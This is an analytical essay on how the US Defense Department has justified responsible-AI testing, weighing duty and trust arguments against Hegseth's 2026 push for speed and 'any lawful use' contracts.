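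In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common evaluation system called MYSTIC DEPOT. It would include benchmarks specific to government work and a harness that can assess any vendor's AI (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, 2026). The system would be a much larger version of what the center bought for its logistics projects in 2020. The benchmarks must be hard for vendors to game by fitting their models to the test. The harness must also run automated attacks, simulate failing networks, and compare how people, AI and mixed teams perform the same task. Such simulations would let testers sample more of the conditions that an ordinary test leaves out, but only those that someone thinks to include.

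## Responsible practice as a duty and as a condition for trust

### What Tame and her colleagues said

Testing and documentation take time and money, so the department's leaders have had to justify them. They have argued that the department owes lawful and ethical conduct to the people its AI affects, whether or not the department benefits, and that commanders won't use AI they don't trust.

No direct statement by Tame of either reason has turned up. Nextgov's coverage of her February 2021 talk doesn't quote her on ethics or trust. She may have discussed both on the Army's podcast, but this can't be confirmed from the unattributed notes, so it is safer to attribute the argument to the center.

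Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who became the JAIC's director in October 2020, told a defense industry audience in March 2021, "From an ethical baseline comes trust in AI systems", according to Defense One's *China Is ‘Danger Close’ to US in AI Race*. He rejected the suggestion that the department's ethics guidelines were slowing it down, and argued that commanders would not use AI they did not trust. The same article reports that officials from the JAIC and three intelligence organizations agreed that attention to ethics was a key to adoption. It does not name the JAIC official, but it quotes Patel and never mentions Tame, so the official was probably Patel.

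The argument later became department policy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, traces the policy to the 2022 responsible AI plan, which presented responsible AI as a way to overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speed adoption.

### The duty argument

The department's legal duties predate its use of AI. Sean Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, points out that the department based the five principles on the law of war, the Constitution and Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces (Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. A commander who attacks on a program's recommendation still has that duty, and can hardly meet it without knowing how often the program misidentifies a civilian truck as a military one. Somebody therefore has to test the program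 and tell the commander the results. On this view, testing is part of obeying the law and would be required even if every commander already trusted the program.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues on historical grounds that AI does not change who is responsible. Artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons each put more distance between the people who use force and the people who suffer it, and AI continues the trend without altering "the moral structure that governs it". This seems right for a program that advises a commander. It seems less convincing for a program whose behavior nobody could have predicted, because we usually blame people for what they could have foreseen. But that is a reason to find out more about such a program before fielding it.

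The duty argument doesn't settle how much testing is enough, and it can even support moving faster. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump wrote that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". If a particular tool does that, each month of delay means more civilian deaths, and the department has a duty to field it quickly. But officials can't tell which tools do it without testing them, so this is a better reason to pay for faster tests than to skip them.

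### The trust argument

Groen argues that the department can't get its AI into wide use without responsible practice. The argument rests on three claims, each true some of the time: commanders don't use AI that they distrust, they come to trust it when they have evidence that it works in the places where they will use it, and careful design and testing produce that evidence.

The claim that people don't use what they distrust holds only when they have a choice. A commander can usually leave a targeting aid switched off, but a clerk can't refuse the office software. Managers can also reward use directly. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. This gives a program office that wants to keep its funding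 a reason to push its tool on people whether or not they trust it.

The claim that trust needs evidence is even weaker. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people weigh advice from AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with help from either a human or an AI adviser. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Participants were also influenced by whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent, which suggests that a confident sales pitch could win trust without good testing. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results may not apply to trained officers. Still, a department that gives millions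 of people their first short course in AI should worry about creating many users with only a little knowledge.

Distrust can be mistaken too, as with the test pilots who overrode an AI too early because its tactics were unfamiliar. Suppose an analyst working alone identifies 80 vehicles out of 100 correctly. With a program that gets 95 right, she would get 15 more right by always following it than by ignoring it. But if the program gets only 60 right in snow, she would get 20 fewer right by following it there. The department should want her to trust the program in the conditions where it does well, so she needs to know what those conditions are.

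This creates a difficulty for Groen's last step, because honest testing sometimes produces bad results, which ought to reduce trust. Responsible practice speeds adoption only when a tool passes, and slows it otherwise. Groen could answer that troops would have abandoned the bad tools eventually. Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, made a similar point in Defense One's report, warning that bias can break an algorithm and lead people to abandon tools that could have been decisive in combat. He said companies tend to build for balanced datasets, such as cats versus dogs, while the military may be looking for a launcher when the enemy has only one or two. A model could do well in a demonstration and then miss the launcher. So the trust argument looks better over several years than at the moment of adoption.

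There is some evidence on whether projects wait for safeguards. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
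- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets, the six guidelines of 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding.

Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten is a small share of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026. But the answers show that a project can get funding and staff without safeguards in place. The survey did not cover whether troops trusted the systems, so it can't show whether missing safeguards will put them off later.

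When people will adopt AI without safeguards, the trust argument gives the department no reason to add any, so only the duty argument remains. This is a serious weakness, because safeguards matter most when people trust AI blindly. An official who has defended testing only as a way to speed adoption will have little argument for it when adoption is already fast.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives a stronger practical reason. "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", he said in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Good testing helps systems work as intended and helps operators understand their limits. Testing is useful however much operators trust the system, because a tool that picks the wrong target wastes a missile and may kill a civilian.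 But only the duty argument covers harms that don't affect the mission, such as when a very effective surveillance program violates the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the operation.

### Tools and "moral agents"

The Convergence's notes to the podcast with Tame, Patel and Pinelis include the question, "How do we make sure that the tools developed are used by moral agents?" In philosophy, a moral agent is someone who can tell right from wrong, act accordingly and be held accountable for the result. According to the notes, having the right humans operate these systems will become even more important.

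Most of the center's work on ethics concerned the tools' data, documentation and test scores, but a reliable tool can still be misused. Suppose engineers have carefully tested a program that recognizes faces in a crowd, and an official uses it to track people at a lawful protest. The program is reliable and its records are in order, so more testing would not stop the official. Restricting access might, if a supervisor also checks who uses the program and why.

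Even conscientious operators need to know a model's limits. An officer who doesn't know that a model fails in snow may use it in snow. Pinelis wanted tools that would "remind the human" when a model was not suited to certain inputs, according to FedScoop. Such reminders help careful operators, but a careless one can click past them, so the training and selection of operators matter as well.

The question also applies to people who never operate the system. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) adapts the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the new version, you design an AI model that chooses the track, and the article asks whether having "only" designed it relieves you of all responsibility for who dies. It seems not to, since the designer decides which outcomes the model should treat as better.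 The center's ethics training fits this wider view of responsibility, because it included budget and acquisition staff as well as engineers.

Designers will matter more as AI takes over more of the steps. Agent Network, a project in Hegseth's strategy, is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it). If agents carry out most of that sequence, the operator at the end has fewer decisions to make and less time to make them, so more of the moral judgment falls to the people who set the agents' limits and approve their use. Trump's June memorandum keeps commanders accountable for lawful use and orders a curriculum on what current AI can and can't do, which would help them understand their tools. Nobody in these sources has proposed a way to select people for good judgment, so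 the podcast's question remains mostly unanswered.

### The case for speed

The obvious objection is that all this takes too long. Groen denied that ethics rules slowed the department down, but Defense One's account of his speech includes no figures to support him. Courtney says the services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. They also have no obligation to accept each other's test evidence, so if the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force program that monitors aircraft engines, its testers would start again. By the time they finished, the vendor might have released a better model.

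Hegseth built his strategy on this concern. He wanted the department to field the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted operators to try new tools early and developers to collect the operators' feedback within days.

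For office work this is a reasonable approach. Errors in a draft email or a parts order usually do little harm and are easy to notice, so the department may learn more from a month of use than from a month of testing. The approach is much worse for targeting, where the department may learn of an error only from a civilian's death, or never learn of it. Hegseth doesn't make this distinction when he compares the risks. It also isn't clear that ethics work causes much of the delay. The delays Courtney describes come largely from security approvals and duplicated tests. The department's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, so it is unlikely to be holding up hundreds of projects. Oliverio reports that its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

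Courtney accepts the need for speed but wants evidence to keep up with it. Courtney argues that the earlier responsible AI framework suited a department at peace, and that the new orders require "trust at speed". One proposed remedy is a tiered certification scheme for AI, which would address the duplication without giving up the tests and seems better than having a board waive requirements one at a time.

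Hegseth also redefined responsible AI. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and called for models free of vendors' usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts and told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line. He did not mention the five principles. His definition keeps the legal part of the duty argument, but it drops any ethical limit beyond the law and leaves out the evidence on which Groen had based trust.

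Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticized the strategy for not mentioning ethical use. The article argued that "any lawful use" would hold AI only to the legal standard for force in general, and that commanders might be confused about whether "meaningful human control" still applied. The confusion is plausible, though the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which Hegseth did not rescind, uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trump ordered an update to that directive in June.

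Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at a free-market think tank, objected to the strategy's demand for benchmarks of model "objectivity". In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he agreed that military AI needs to be factually accurate but asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to attack first. These are judgments under uncertainty, with no known correct answers to score them against. The department has nonetheless continued with the policy. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department's contracting policy chief sent acquisition leaders guidance in October 2026 on buying AI that supports Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

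The demand for unrestricted use led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

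Other instructions from 2025 and 2026 restored some of what Hegseth left out. The annual defense act that Trump signed in December 2025 required the department to set up a team to assess AI models. Courtney notes that the team's framework must include testing procedures and "principles for the ethical use of AI". Trump's June memorandum calls for faster adoption but also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the 2020 principle that AI must be governable. The memorandum also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.
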